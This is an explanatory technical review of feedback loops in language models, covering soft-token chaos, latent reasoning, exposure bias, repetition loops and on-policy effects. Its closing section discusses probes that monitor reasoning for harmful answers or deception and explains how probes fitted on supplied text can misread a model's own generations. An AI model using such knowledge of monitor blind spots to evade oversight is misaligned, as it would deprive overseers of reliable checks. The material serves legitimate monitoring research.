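Soft Thinking, a recent method for running reasoning models, averages the embeddings of the most probable tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and feeds this "soft token" back into the model. The soft token changes smoothly with the model's scores, so researchers can use an ordinary Lyapunov exponent to measure how fast small changes in the scores grow around the loop. Jones studied a version that averages over the whole vocabulary, in 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

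### The soft-token map

The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and represents each as an embedding of 896 numbers. The model reads a fixed prompt of 37 tokens followed by one embedding, x. From these it computes a score for every token, z(x), and the next input is

F(x) = Eᵀ·softmax(z(x)/T).

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T sets how even they are. E is the table of embeddings, with one row per token, so multiplying by Eᵀ averages the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The new embedding then replaces the old one at the same position after the unchanged prompt, so the context never grows.

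With this window, the network carries nothing from one step to the next except the embedding it feeds back. If an experimenter supplies recorded soft tokens instead, each output depends only on the current input, so a disturbance to one input has no effect after that step. Without the loop, the network therefore has no dynamics. The same would be true of the one-unit network with a = 0, where the old state contributes nothing and any growth has to come through the feedback.

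### The derivative of one step

To find out whether a disturbance grows, Jones differentiated F. The chain rule splits the calculation into three parts. A small change in x first changes the network's final hidden vector, by an amount given by the network's Jacobian J. The model multiplies this vector by E to get the scores, because it uses the same table for input and output. Raising the score of token i by a small amount δ then raises its probability by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δ/T and lowers that of every other token j by pᵢpⱼδ/T. Finally, the changed probabilities shift the average embedding. Multiplied together, these parts give

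DF(x) = (1/T)·Σ_p·J(x),

where Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities. It measures how widely the embeddings of the likely tokens are spread.

If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance is p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ, where d is the difference between their embeddings. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.0099 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The same small change in the hidden vector therefore moves the next input about 25 times as far when the two tokens are equally likely.

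Temperature affects p(1 − p)/T both through the factor 1/T and through the probability p. The table gives this quantity for two tokens whose scores differ by 1 and for two tokens with equal scores.

| Temperature | Scores differ by 1 | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 2.5 |

At high temperature both values are small, and Jones proved that above some temperature the loop settles at the same fixed point from any start. The proof's threshold is at least 2,700, far above the highest temperature at which the unsteered models were chaotic, about 1.9. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding, and disturbances pass around it only when the top tokens are nearly tied.

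The network itself is also necessary for chaos in this model. If it passed x straight through to the output, every step would lower an energy function, which would rule out both cycles and chaos.

### Stretching in one step and over many

A loop can be stable even if its individual steps stretch some disturbances. Jones examined a cycle of eight soft tokens in which every step stretched disturbances in some direction, by factors of 1.2 to 21. Over the whole cycle, disturbances in every direction shrank, because later steps squeezed the directions that earlier steps had stretched.

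The derivatives along a recording can still show whether the loop is stable if one multiplies enough of them together. In 24 test cases, the stretching over single steps gave the right sign for the long-run exponent 13 times, while products over blocks of 16 steps did so 22 times. These derivatives are closed-loop derivatives taken along a recording, as in Lu and colleagues' work on the Lorenz system.

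### Repeating texts and chaos

Jones varied the temperature and the strength of steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state at one layer. The main vector was the difference between the model's average internal states on philosophical and on neutral sentences, and in the main scan its length was 6% to 8% of that of a typical state. Because the vector is constant, it adds no term of its own to the loop's derivative, and it affects the loop mostly by changing which tokens compete. In the chaotic cases, the step from hidden vector to next input stretched disturbances about 13 times as much as in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature, while the network itself stretched them by almost the same amount in both.

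The main scan covered 262,144 combinations of the two settings. For each, Jones discarded the first 300 steps and called the loop chaotic if, over the next 300, its largest exponent exceeded 0.001 and no period of up to 32 steps appeared. By this criterion, 30% of the combinations were chaotic. In a random sample of those, 74% had not settled into a cycle after 100,000 steps, and the rest were long transients. Jones chose this region after inspecting earlier scans, and in a much wider range of settings with the same prompt, 7% of the combinations were chaotic.

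Chaos does not require the philosophical vector, or any steering. Random vectors of the same length made at least as many combinations chaotic, and temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 dense models scanned on regular grids. Chaos also appeared with every prompt tried on the small model, though the settings that produced it differed between prompts. It also occurred in a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, where 21% of the combinations in one steered scan were chaotic.

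When the loop is not chaotic, it usually settles into a cycle, and the most probable tokens at each step form a repeating text. One such cycle has three states, whose top tokens are a blank line, "The" and "existence", with probabilities of 0.74, 0.36 and 0.21. With the same settings, a different starting embedding leads to the text "is it is it". The loop has no outside input, so the starting embedding determines which of the two texts it repeats.

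Jones proved that three cycles, of periods 8, 3 and 2, exist in the full network and attract nearby states. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. The cycles of periods 2 and 3 both occur at the same settings. The neighbourhoods in which attraction is guaranteed have radii of only 2⁻⁶⁸¹ and 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, so the proofs don't determine which cycle an ordinary starting state will reach. Nobody has a comparable proof of the chaos, and the evidence for it comes from long simulations.

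The derivatives also predict some of the loop's timing. As the steering strength passes a critical value, a cycle can disappear, but trajectories still slow down near the place where it used to be. Close to that value, one trip around the former cycle changes the position u along the slow direction to

u′ = u + aε + bu²,

where ε is the distance past the critical value. The coefficients a and b come from the network's derivatives, not from fitting observed trajectories. For the "is it" cycle, this equation predicted passages of 144, 71, 34 and 14 trips at four increasing values of ε, and the network took exactly that many.

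Jones then wrote down forecasts for four other critical points before running the trajectories. A continuous-time version of the equation came within one trip of the measured value in 42 of 48 cases. The other six forecasts were all for the same critical point and were 3% to 5% too long. This version was only the secondary forecast in the first half of the test, and Jones made it the primary one after the original primary forecast missed once.

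### Chaos behind a repeating text

The printed text is not enough to replay a soft-token loop, because the loop prints only the most probable token, while the next input depends on all the probabilities. In one scan, Jones found 182 chaotic loops, 65 of which printed text that repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps measured. In the clearest case, the text repeated every seven tokens. The last token in each cycle was always a double line break, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

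Someone who read the text would conclude that this loop was periodic. Replaying it requires the soft tokens themselves, saved at full precision.

### Batch layout as a disturbance

The text can also depend on how many other requests the processor handles in the same batch, because batch size affects rounding. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the small model twice each in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout between runs.

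Within 1,500 steps, 190 of the chaotic pairs moved more than 1% apart, while 182 of the periodic pairs stayed closer than that. Over the last 500 steps, the printed texts differed in 173 of the chaotic pairs and 7 of the periodic ones. With the layout fixed, repeated runs were identical to the last bit. The chaotic pairs separated at about the time predicted from their Lyapunov exponents, which is good evidence that the small differences grew exponentially. The evidence for exponential growth between tokens was much weaker in the ordinary greedy runs of the previous section, where a near-tie could explain the jump.

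In the 16-bit format that many practical systems use, almost all pairs, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. The regimes could be clearly distinguished only at higher precision.

Jones also tested whether these differences affect a model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 grade-school maths problems with Soft Thinking, first in batches of 16 and then in batches of 8. Unlike in the loop above, the context grows during this procedure. In one condition, Jones opened the loop by feeding both runs soft tokens recorded in a third run.

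| What the model read back | Answers that changed with batch size |
|---|---|
| Its own soft tokens | 21% |
| Soft tokens from a recorded run | 6% |
| Only its most probable token, same procedure | 17.6% |
| Its own text, ordinary greedy chain of thought | 2.3% |

Replaying the soft tokens removed most of the changes, so those changes depended on rounding differences passing around the loop. It is hard to blame soft tokens in particular, because feeding back a single token in the same procedure did about as badly (third row). The procedure also got only 22% to 30% of answers correct, compared with 89% for the ordinary chain of thought.

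Three dedicated reasoning models got 74% to 90% of answers right. Changing the batch size changed 14.5% to 28.9% of their Soft Thinking answers, nearly all on problems where the model ran out of steps. When the model finished in time under both batch sizes, only 3 of 480 answers changed.

Jones states that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system from the soft-token map, and some of the results suggest how different. At the smallest distance tested, the slow passages near a vanished cycle lasted 120 steps on average in the exact loop, but only about 8 when Jones replaced the full average with an average of eight sampled tokens. Ordinary answers to multiplication problems were 7.1 percentage points less accurate for prompts whose soft-token loop was chaotic, but this gap vanished after Jones controlled for problem difficulty.

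A longer window does not necessarily make the loop less chaotic, however. When Qwen2.5-7B read its last 8 or 16 soft tokens, the loop was chaotic at more than four-fifths of the temperatures tested, compared with a third when it read only the last one.

### Hidden vectors as the next input

Latent-reasoning models skip the probabilities as well. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) describes a special token that starts the reasoning phase, after which the model uses its final hidden vector directly as the next input embedding. After a number of these steps, another special token ends the phase, and the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

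During the reasoning phase the model never chooses a token, so it leaves no text to replay. The vectors have no built-in translation into words. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, converted the vectors of one such model into its most probable tokens, but the tokens made no sense and often repeated. Levy and colleagues' conclusion that the tokens are a transformer's state doesn't hold here, because the next step also depends on vectors that aren't recorded as tokens. A researcher who saves the vectors can still replay them in the usual way.

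Training has a related problem because teacher forcing requires a correct sequence to feed the model. A dataset may contain correct reasoning in words, but it contains no correct hidden vectors. Coconut, one of the latent-reasoning methods that Fahes and colleagues tested, trains with the loop closed. It replaces the written reasoning in stages with the model's own vectors and scores only the text that follows them. Producing n vectors takes n + 1 sequential passes.

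Fahes and colleagues argue that such vectors move further from anything the model met in teacher-forced training as the sequence gets longer, because the model computes each one from its earlier vectors. They support this with accuracy scores, not measured distances between vectors. They trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the grade-school maths problems. It scored 44.7% after ordinary teacher-forced training with written reasoning. When Coconut replaced one third, two thirds and then all of the reasoning, the score fell to 26.0%, 19.4% and 13.6%. With no reasoning, it was 14.0%.

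These figures are consistent with the argument but don't isolate the effect of drift, since each stage also removes written reasoning the model could have used. On three other sets of maths problems, scores did not fall steadily from stage to stage.

### Soft tokens computed from correct text

Fahes and colleagues also varied the length of the loop while keeping the written reasoning in the training data. Their method, soft teacher forcing, runs the model once on the correct text to get a soft token at each position, which depends only on the correct words before it. The model then trains on random blends of these soft tokens and the correct embeddings. In another version, the model fed each soft token back to produce the next, and accuracy fell after more than a few passes. This is better evidence that self-generated inputs cause the harm, although the lost accuracy could come partly from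 harder training.

With a single pass, the method improved on ordinary training by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points across seven models. Random noise, which had stabilised Jaeger's melody network, helped much less here. Gemma2-2B scored 45.6% with the best of seven noise levels and 48.5% with soft teacher forcing.

The improvement appeared mainly when the model went back to reading ordinary tokens after training. The table shows Gemma2-2B's accuracy on the grade-school problems with different kinds of feedback.

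| Fed back when answering | Ordinary training | Soft teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| Equal blend of token and soft token | 44.0% | 46.5% |
| Soft token | 41.6% | 43.3% |

The model trained on soft tokens with the loop open lost 5.2 points when it ran on its own soft tokens, more than the 3.1 points the ordinarily trained model lost. In training, its soft tokens had always followed correct text, and none had come from an earlier soft token.

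### States supplied by another model

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) uses a second, already trained language model as a teacher to supply the feedback missing from the training text. The paper's model, LIFT, receives an ordinary token and a "state" at every position. The state consists of the 1,024 largest next-token probabilities. LIFT uses them to average the corresponding tokens into a soft token, which it combines with the ordinary token's embedding. During training, the teacher reads the same text and computes all the states in one parallel pass. After training, LIFT feeds back its own states. The states hold probabilities rather than hidden vectors because probabilities mean the same thing in two models with the same vocabulary, whereas the models' hidden vectors have no coordinates in common.

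To guard against drift, an extra term in the training loss pushes LIFT's predictions towards the teacher's, and in the last 10% of training LIFT reads its own states instead of the teacher's.

Tirosh and colleagues measured the remaining drop in performance using perplexity, a text-prediction score where lower is better. For a model with 135 million parameters, the perplexity was 30.25 with the teacher's states and 30.57 with its own, a difference of 0.32. Without the extra loss term, the difference was 0.51.

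The tokens came from recorded text in both conditions, so the experiment closed the loop only for the states. It can't show how errors in the states and errors in the tokens would combine in free running. The teacher had also trained on about twice as much text, so its states may have helped partly because they contained better predictions, and some of the 0.32 may not be due to drift.

LIFT kept most of its benefit even without training on its own states. A 1-billion-parameter LIFT that read the teacher's states throughout training reached a perplexity of 19.07, compared with 18.81 for the full method and 19.79 for an ordinary transformer trained on the same text. Closing the loop therefore harmed LIFT much less than it harmed Rivkind and Barak's rectified units. However, a small LIFT that trained on its own states from the start, without a teacher, only matched an ordinary transformer given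 the same computation.

Feeding states back can also let a model solve problems that its layers alone cannot. In one test, a two-layer model had to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. An ordinary transformer did no better than chance on series of 12 or more rearrangements, even after eight times as much training. LIFT solved every 12-step series with that same transformer as its teacher. With a recurrent teacher, it solved 96% of 32-step series, although it had trained on at most 16 steps.

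On ordinary language tasks, the chain of states appears to matter over much shorter distances. Tirosh and colleagues compared two ways for LIFT to read a prompt. In the first, LIFT reads token by token and passes each state to the next position. In the second, it reads the whole prompt once without states, then again with the states from the first reading. The second method carries states forward only one step, yet scores on three groups of benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points. The comparison resembles a test of the echo state property because it uses identical tokens with two very different sets of starting states, but it measures scores rather than the distance between states. The result suggests that the tokens largely determine what LIFT gets from its states when it reads a supplied prompt.

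## Language models drifting or repeating on their own text

Fahes and colleagues worried that each hidden vector a model generates and takes back as input moves it further from the inputs it was trained on. The same worry about ordinary tokens is much older. Language models learn from text that people wrote, but in use they continue their own text. If a mistake creates an unfamiliar context that leads to more mistakes, quality should fall steadily as the text gets longer. Researchers call this exposure bias, and many have proposed replacements for teacher forcing to avoid it.

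### Swapping the model's text for real text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, asked how seriously errors build up when a language model continues its own text. An earlier version, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), gives the details. The main model was a 16-layer transformer trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. Each test began with 20 words of a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words taken either from the same article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more words. If errors build up, the final 20 words should be better after a real prefix, and the advantage should grow as the prefix gets longer.

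They scored the continuations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. For a second measure, they trained a small transformer on text from a larger one and treated the larger one's probabilities as correct. They could then calculate the small model's error in predicting the next word at any point, even in text it had written itself. In the table, a ratio of 1 means a prefix did as well as real text, and higher ratios mean it did worse.

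| Prefix | Ratio for BLEU | Ratio for next-word error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.998 to 1.003 | 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Real text with its words shuffled | 1.06 to 1.10 | 1.87 to 1.89 |

Neither ratio for the model's own text rose steadily with length. BLEU alone would be weak evidence, because even shuffling the words lowered it by less than a tenth. The next-word error is much more sensitive, and the model's own text raised it by only 1% to 3%. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave an average of 3.61 to continuations that followed 60 real words and 3.59 to those that followed 60 words written by the model.

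He and colleagues also let the model keep writing after a shuffled prefix. The damage shrank as the model got further from the shuffled words, an effect they call self-recovery. The output recovered, but the state as a whole did not, because the shuffled words were still in the context. In Rivkind and Barak's kicked networks, the output could also recover when the whole state had not.

Theory gives a reason to expect a small effect. By the product equation in the first section, the teacher-forced loss summed over a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the free-running model writes that text. Lowering the loss therefore brings the model's free-running output closer to the training text. An imperfect model could still have larger errors on its own text if it errs most after the text it writes too often. He and colleagues construct such a model for two-letter texts of A and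 B in which all four combinations are equally common. It starts with A 90% of the time, and its probabilities for the second letter are off by 0.4 after A but exact after B. (They print a probability of 0.5 after A, which must be a slip, since it would make that error zero.) The average error is 0.2 on real texts and 0.36 on the model's own. They argue that training is unlikely to produce this model, because the letter that is most common in the training data should be both the one the model starts with most often and the one it continues best.

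He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignores its context entirely would pass the test perfectly, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the text is good. They also sampled words at random in the tests they describe, and later work shows that the method of choosing words matters a great deal. Farid finds that GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, write coherent text only in a narrow band of temperatures. They repeat themselves at lower temperatures and become incoherent at higher ones, and for some prompts no temperature works.

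### Removing the sampled characters from the loop

Two runs can drift apart even if both remain well written. In a 2026 experiment, Irrgang tested whether this requires feedback, using a mixture of character-level transformers for two languages. In one condition, each sampled character became part of the next input. In the other, Irrgang kept the models, seeds and per-step probabilities the same but left the sampled characters out of the input.

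With feedback, divergence accumulated at 0.689 nats per character (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms), compared with zero to machine precision without it. The text generated with feedback also switched between regimes a median of three times, compared with zero without feedback. Its fidelity to the seed text fell from 79% to 54%, while fidelity without feedback was 93%.

The zero follows from the design, because a different sample can't change any later prediction if no sampled character enters the input. Any transformer would give the same result, so it is a check on the code, not a finding about the model.

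The figure of 0.689 is also less informative than it looks. Irrgang uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and ln 2, or 0.693, for distributions with no overlap. If the reported rate is an average of this quantity per character, it is close to its maximum, which would explain why it stayed the same when Irrgang varied the share of characters fed back by a factor of a thousand, or delayed them by up to 100 steps. This reading also fits a control with two models of the same language, where the rate was 22 times lower.

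Irrgang's runs also kept diverging when random characters replaced the model's own in the input, although the rate differed by about 35% between the kinds of characters. Varied input therefore seems to be enough for some lasting divergence, whether or not the model wrote it. The changes of regime are a real finding, because a free-running model could have returned to the language of its seed, much as He and colleagues' model recovered from shuffled words. The first 1,000 characters of a run didn't show which regime it would end up in.

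### Sentences that become more likely with each copy

The most common failure under greedy decoding is a loop. The small reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested often looped, and older models do the same with ordinary prose. Given the start of an article about a lunar crater, one model wrote two sensible sentences and then repeated the second until it reached its length limit.

That example comes from *Learning to Break the Loop* by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), who explained such loops with an open-loop measurement. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and gave a transformer with 750 million parameters 100 copies of each in a row. At every copy, they recorded the probability of each word given everything before it. One earlier copy was enough to raise the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further copies raised it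 more, until it levelled off. The probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce. People almost never repeat a whole sentence, and the rate in the Wikipedia corpus was 0.02%.

Xu and colleagues also counted how often the model gave the sentence's next word the highest probability. If it does so at every position after n copies, greedy decoding in the closed loop must write the sentence again. The context then holds n + 1 copies, which is the next case in the open-loop measurement, and the words are usually at least as probable there. Because the supplied text is identical to what the model would have written, the open-loop measurement also applies to the closed loop in this case. The published averages can't show whether a particular sentence will keep repeating, though, because a single word where another continuation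 is more probable is enough to end the repetition.

Random sampling makes escape easier. The table takes an invented sentence of ten tokens and gives every token the same, constant probability.

| Probability of each token | Chance of another full copy | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 99 |

Greedy decoding would repeat the sentence forever in all four rows, because any token with a probability above 0.5 is the first choice.

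To show that the rising probabilities cause the loops, Xu and colleagues trained the model on repeated sentences with a penalty that taught it to make each copy less probable than the one before. The model then repeated itself much less in free running, and it predicted ordinary text as well as before. The training used only supplied text, so an open-loop correction reduced a closed-loop failure.

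### Leaving a repetition loop

Farid treats a loop as a well that gets deeper while the model is in it. The depth is the gap Δ between the score of the repeating token and that of its best competitor. At temperature T, the chance of picking the competitor is roughly e^(−Δ/T). A run of N tokens can therefore expect about one escape when N·e^(−Δ/T) = 1, which gives

T = Δ / ln N.

With a gap of 7, this temperature is 1.5 for a run of 100 tokens and 0.76 for a run of 10,000. Farid found that in GPT-2 and Pythia, escapes follow this law and larger models need higher temperatures to leave the same kind of loop. The gap grows with repetition and then levels off, as Xu and colleagues' probabilities do. If it kept growing fast enough, escapes would become rare so quickly that a run might never leave the loop.

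Farid tried several ways to get GPT-2 out of its loops, including raising the temperature when a loop began and deleting the text back to where it started. These removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the loop being stored in the context, not in the sampling procedure. That explanation fits the failure of higher temperatures better than the failure of deletion, because deletion removes the copies from the context.

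Repeated text in the context can sustain a loop because attention lets the model copy it. Some attention heads, called induction heads, match the current token to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Each repetition of a sentence gives these heads another match. Models also repeat strings of random words, which supports this account because the meaning of those strings gives the model no reason to repeat them. Xu and colleagues also suspect a copying shortcut, but their evidence is output probabilities, which don't show which heads are responsible.

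*Circular Reasoning* (2026) examines attention in reasoning models as a loop begins. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal samples, attention shifted sharply at the onset towards opening tokens at which the model was very uncertain. The paper calls this shift a key driver of loops, but a comparison of finished runs cannot establish that, because being stuck on a problem could cause both the shift and the loop. Farid reports similar behaviour in Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school maths. Below a temperature of 0.6, the model reconsiders the same step until it runs out of tokens.

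### The shape of a repeating trajectory

A model's predictions also trace a simpler path when it processes repeated text. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) represented each position in a text as a point whose coordinates are the model's log-probabilities for the next token. The correlation dimension describes how the number of pairs of points closer than r grows with r. If doubling r quadruples that number, the dimension is 2. The dimension was between 1.5 and 2.5 for repeated patterns and about 6.5 for normal text.

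If the model's predictions repeated exactly with the text, they would form a finite set of points, and the dimension would be zero. Du and Tanaka-Ishii interpret a value near 2 as a random walk with a steady memory of earlier states. The predictions may keep shifting slightly because the number of copies in the context keeps growing, as it did in Xu and colleagues' measurements. Rounding could also move the predictions, so Du and Tanaka-Ishii restricted the measurement to larger distances to exclude this effect. Because they supplied the repeated patterns, the low dimension shows how the model responds to repetition but not whether it would have started repeating on its own.

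Loops can also form between whole answers. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), a model paraphrases a text, then repeatedly paraphrases its own output. The wording settles into stable cycles in which earlier versions return. Each paraphrase replaces the previous text, so the context doesn't grow and the model can return to an earlier state, as it can in the soft-token loop where Jones proved that periodic orbits exist. The paper also describes a way to intervene between rounds that breaks the cycles while keeping the meaning.

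### Injecting text into a settled loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much outside text it takes to move such a loop. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini read its own output for 30 rounds, writing at most 120 tokens in each (160 in dialogs). Kaplanski compared three rules for building the next input:

- *Append* adds each output to the end of the text so far.
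- *Replace* keeps only the latest output.
- *Dialog* appends outputs as turns by two alternating speakers.

In the main tests, Kaplanski injected text at round 15 and compared the end of the run with the end of an undisturbed run from the same prompt. An embedding model turned the last 4,000 characters of each run into a vector, and an algorithm sorted the vectors into 12 clusters. Two runs counted as different if they ended in different clusters.

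Under the replace rule, the injected text becomes the next input and overwrites the loop's state. Almost any injection therefore changed the outcome, which made the rule seem extremely fragile. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the text for one round and kept the model's own output as the next input, only 12% to 32% of runs ended elsewhere. In the dialog loop, 62% of runs ended differently after five tokens of off-topic text. Larger doses did not raise that share, so it seems to reflect ordinary variation between runs more than a response to the injected text.

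The append rule gave a clearer dose response. The injected text came from late in another run of the same kind, so it resembled what the model might have written. The loop kept the latest 12,000 characters, and there were 200 runs at each dose.

| Tokens injected | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Jumped to a new cluster at once and ended there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 3.5% |
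| 80 | 58% | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62% | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 16% |

Random sampling alone caused about 35% of undisturbed pairs to end in different clusters. With a 400-token injection, 67% did, so the injection accounts for about 32 percentage points. Off-topic text had little effect in this loop at any dose.

Kaplanski then repeated the experiment with a loop that kept its full history, and more runs failed to recover. Kaplanski concludes that the first loop recovers because it loses the injected text within 10 to 15 rounds. The counts for 400 tokens don't support this conclusion well.

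| 400 tokens injected | Latest 12,000 characters kept | Full history kept |
|---|---|---|
| Jumped to a new cluster at once | 34.5% | 68% |
| Jumped and ended outside the starting cluster | 28% | 53% |
| Jumped and ended in the new cluster | 16% | 29% |
| Share of jumpers that ended outside the starting cluster | 81% | 78% |
| Share of jumpers that ended in the new cluster | 46% | 43% |

The two loops already differ in the first row, where memory size could not yet have mattered. By round 15 the text had reached about 10,000 characters, and 400 tokens add roughly 1,600, so everything still fitted into the smaller memory. Among the runs that jumped, nearly the same share stayed moved in both loops. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the two experiments drew their cluster boundaries differently. Kaplanski also reports that about 36% of runs in the smaller-memory loop jumped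 and ended outside their starting cluster, which is more than the 34.5% that jumped at all by these counts. The injected text would still have been in memory at the end. Later outputs add some 8,000 characters, at about 600 a round, so the injected text would remain within the last 12,000.

Kaplanski tested larger injections with the full history, using 100 runs for each size. After a 1,500-token injection, 94% of runs jumped at once, but that figure means little because the injected text was longer than the 4,000 characters that determine the cluster. By the last round, the model had written all of those characters itself, and 79% of runs had jumped and were still outside their starting cluster. About half were in the cluster they had first jumped to. Some runs would have moved without any injection, and Kaplanski doesn't correct these figures for that.

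Doses above about 250 tokens combined passages from several other runs. When Kaplanski instead repeated one passage to make up 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, 54% to 58% of runs stayed away from their starting cluster, compared with 74% to 79% with combined passages. Xu and colleagues' results might suggest that repetition would have the opposite effect, but their model was much smaller and they measured the probability of copying a sentence word for word. A run in Kaplanski's test can stop copying the passage and still stay on its subject.

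## Language models reading their own answers and those of other models

Most of the passages that Kaplanski injected came from other runs of the same model. Language models also read text by people and by other models, and their predictions can depend on who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave each of several models answers to the same questions, some written by that model and some by other models. Each model was most certain about the next token when the answer was its own.

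Text is on-policy for a model if the model itself sampled it in the same context, and off-policy otherwise. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.

### Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives token v the probability p_v, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p_v·ln p_v,

measured in nats. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.056. The surprise of the token that actually comes next is S = −ln p. In the second example it is 0.01 nats for the likely token and 4.6 for the unlikely one.

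If the model draws the next token from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities, here 0.056 nats. Text from another source can be more or less surprising on average.

### Five models and 20 questions

The main experiments used instruct models, which are pretrained base models that developers have trained further, in post-training, to answer as an assistant. In a first comparison, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Those texts differ in subject and format as well as in origin.

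To make the texts more comparable, G. and Lindsey had Llama and four other instruct models (from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families) answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama then read all the answers as the assistant's turn in a chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text. Its average entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

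To test whether Llama's answers were simply easy for any model to predict, G. and Lindsey had all five models read one another's answers as assistant turns. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama's base model did not have its lowest entropy on the instruct version's answers, but none of the texts it read were its own.

### What "on-policy" describes

These were all open-loop runs on finished answers. When a model reads its own answer after the original prompt, the run is a replay, so "on-policy" describes where the tokens came from, not how the network runs.

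Whether an answer is on-policy also depends on its context. If an experimenter moves a model's answer into the user's turn, the answer is, strictly speaking, off-policy, because the model did not generate it in that position. G. and Lindsey still count such answers as self-generated, so their comparisons across formats concern who wrote the words.

### Model size and training stage

The advantage for a model's own text grew with model size. G. and Lindsey tested two or three instruct models in each of four size classes. The advantage was near zero at about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

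OLMo-3 is an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers released the intermediate versions, which made it possible to follow one model through post-training. Each version read its own text and text by other models.

| Version | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the other two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No advantage | No advantage |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than other text | Higher entropy than other text |
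| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a somewhat wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in this kind of preference training it learns to favour the better of two existing answers. Neither requires the model to run on its own outputs, so open-loop training is enough to produce the effect. G. and Lindsey suggest that such training may make the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so that its own text contains fewer surprising tokens, which lowers the model's entropy further. They do not test this.

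### Internal directions for surprise and entropy

G. and Lindsey also examined how Llama's hidden states vary with surprise and entropy. They grouped the states by, for example, the surprise of the latest token, and averaged each group. As surprise increased, the averages traced a curve through the state space.

They then compared the curves from different conditions using the cosine of the angle between matching points, measured from each curve's centre. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. When the base and instruct models both read web text, the cosines were 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of eight measures of surprise and entropy. When the instruct model read its own chat answers instead, the cosines were −0.06 to −0.38.

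That second comparison changes the model, the format and the origin of the text together. In a control, G. and Lindsey kept the instruct model and the chat format fixed and changed only whether the assistant's turns came from Llama itself or from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions were still nearly orthogonal, so the format and the change of model can't explain most of the difference.

The control doesn't show that the states represent authorship itself. A model with 3 billion parameters writes differently from one with 70 billion, so the style and quality of the turns changed along with their author. Using a replacement model of Llama's size would be a stricter test. It is also unclear how well the curves kept their shape. On a similarity score that ignores rotation, the paper's main text reports 0.2 to 0.5, while its appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight measures.

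### Probes fitted on supplied text

The result matters for probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. Researchers often fit them on supplied text, which is easier to label, and then use them while the model generates text. Suppose surprise moves the state along one axis in supplied text and along a perpendicular axis in the model's own text. A probe that reads only the first axis would then give the same value during generation, however surprising the tokens were. If the cosine between the two axes were negative, the probe would tend to rank the tokens in the wrong order.

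Fitting the probe on replayed text avoids this mismatch, because replay reproduces the states that occurred during generation. Recent tests have had mixed results on whether probes for properties such as harm or deception need to be fitted this way.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. They trained some probes on dataset examples, each placed in a template with a question about whether the example was harmful, and others on the model's own reasoning. The table gives the probes' scores on the model's own reasoning. Each score is the percentage chance that a probe ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, and random guessing would score 50.

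| Model | All tokens, fitted on templates | All tokens, fitted on own reasoning | Last token, fitted on templates | Last token, fitted on own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 94.5 | 97.1 | 68.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 96.8 | 53.0 | 88.7 |
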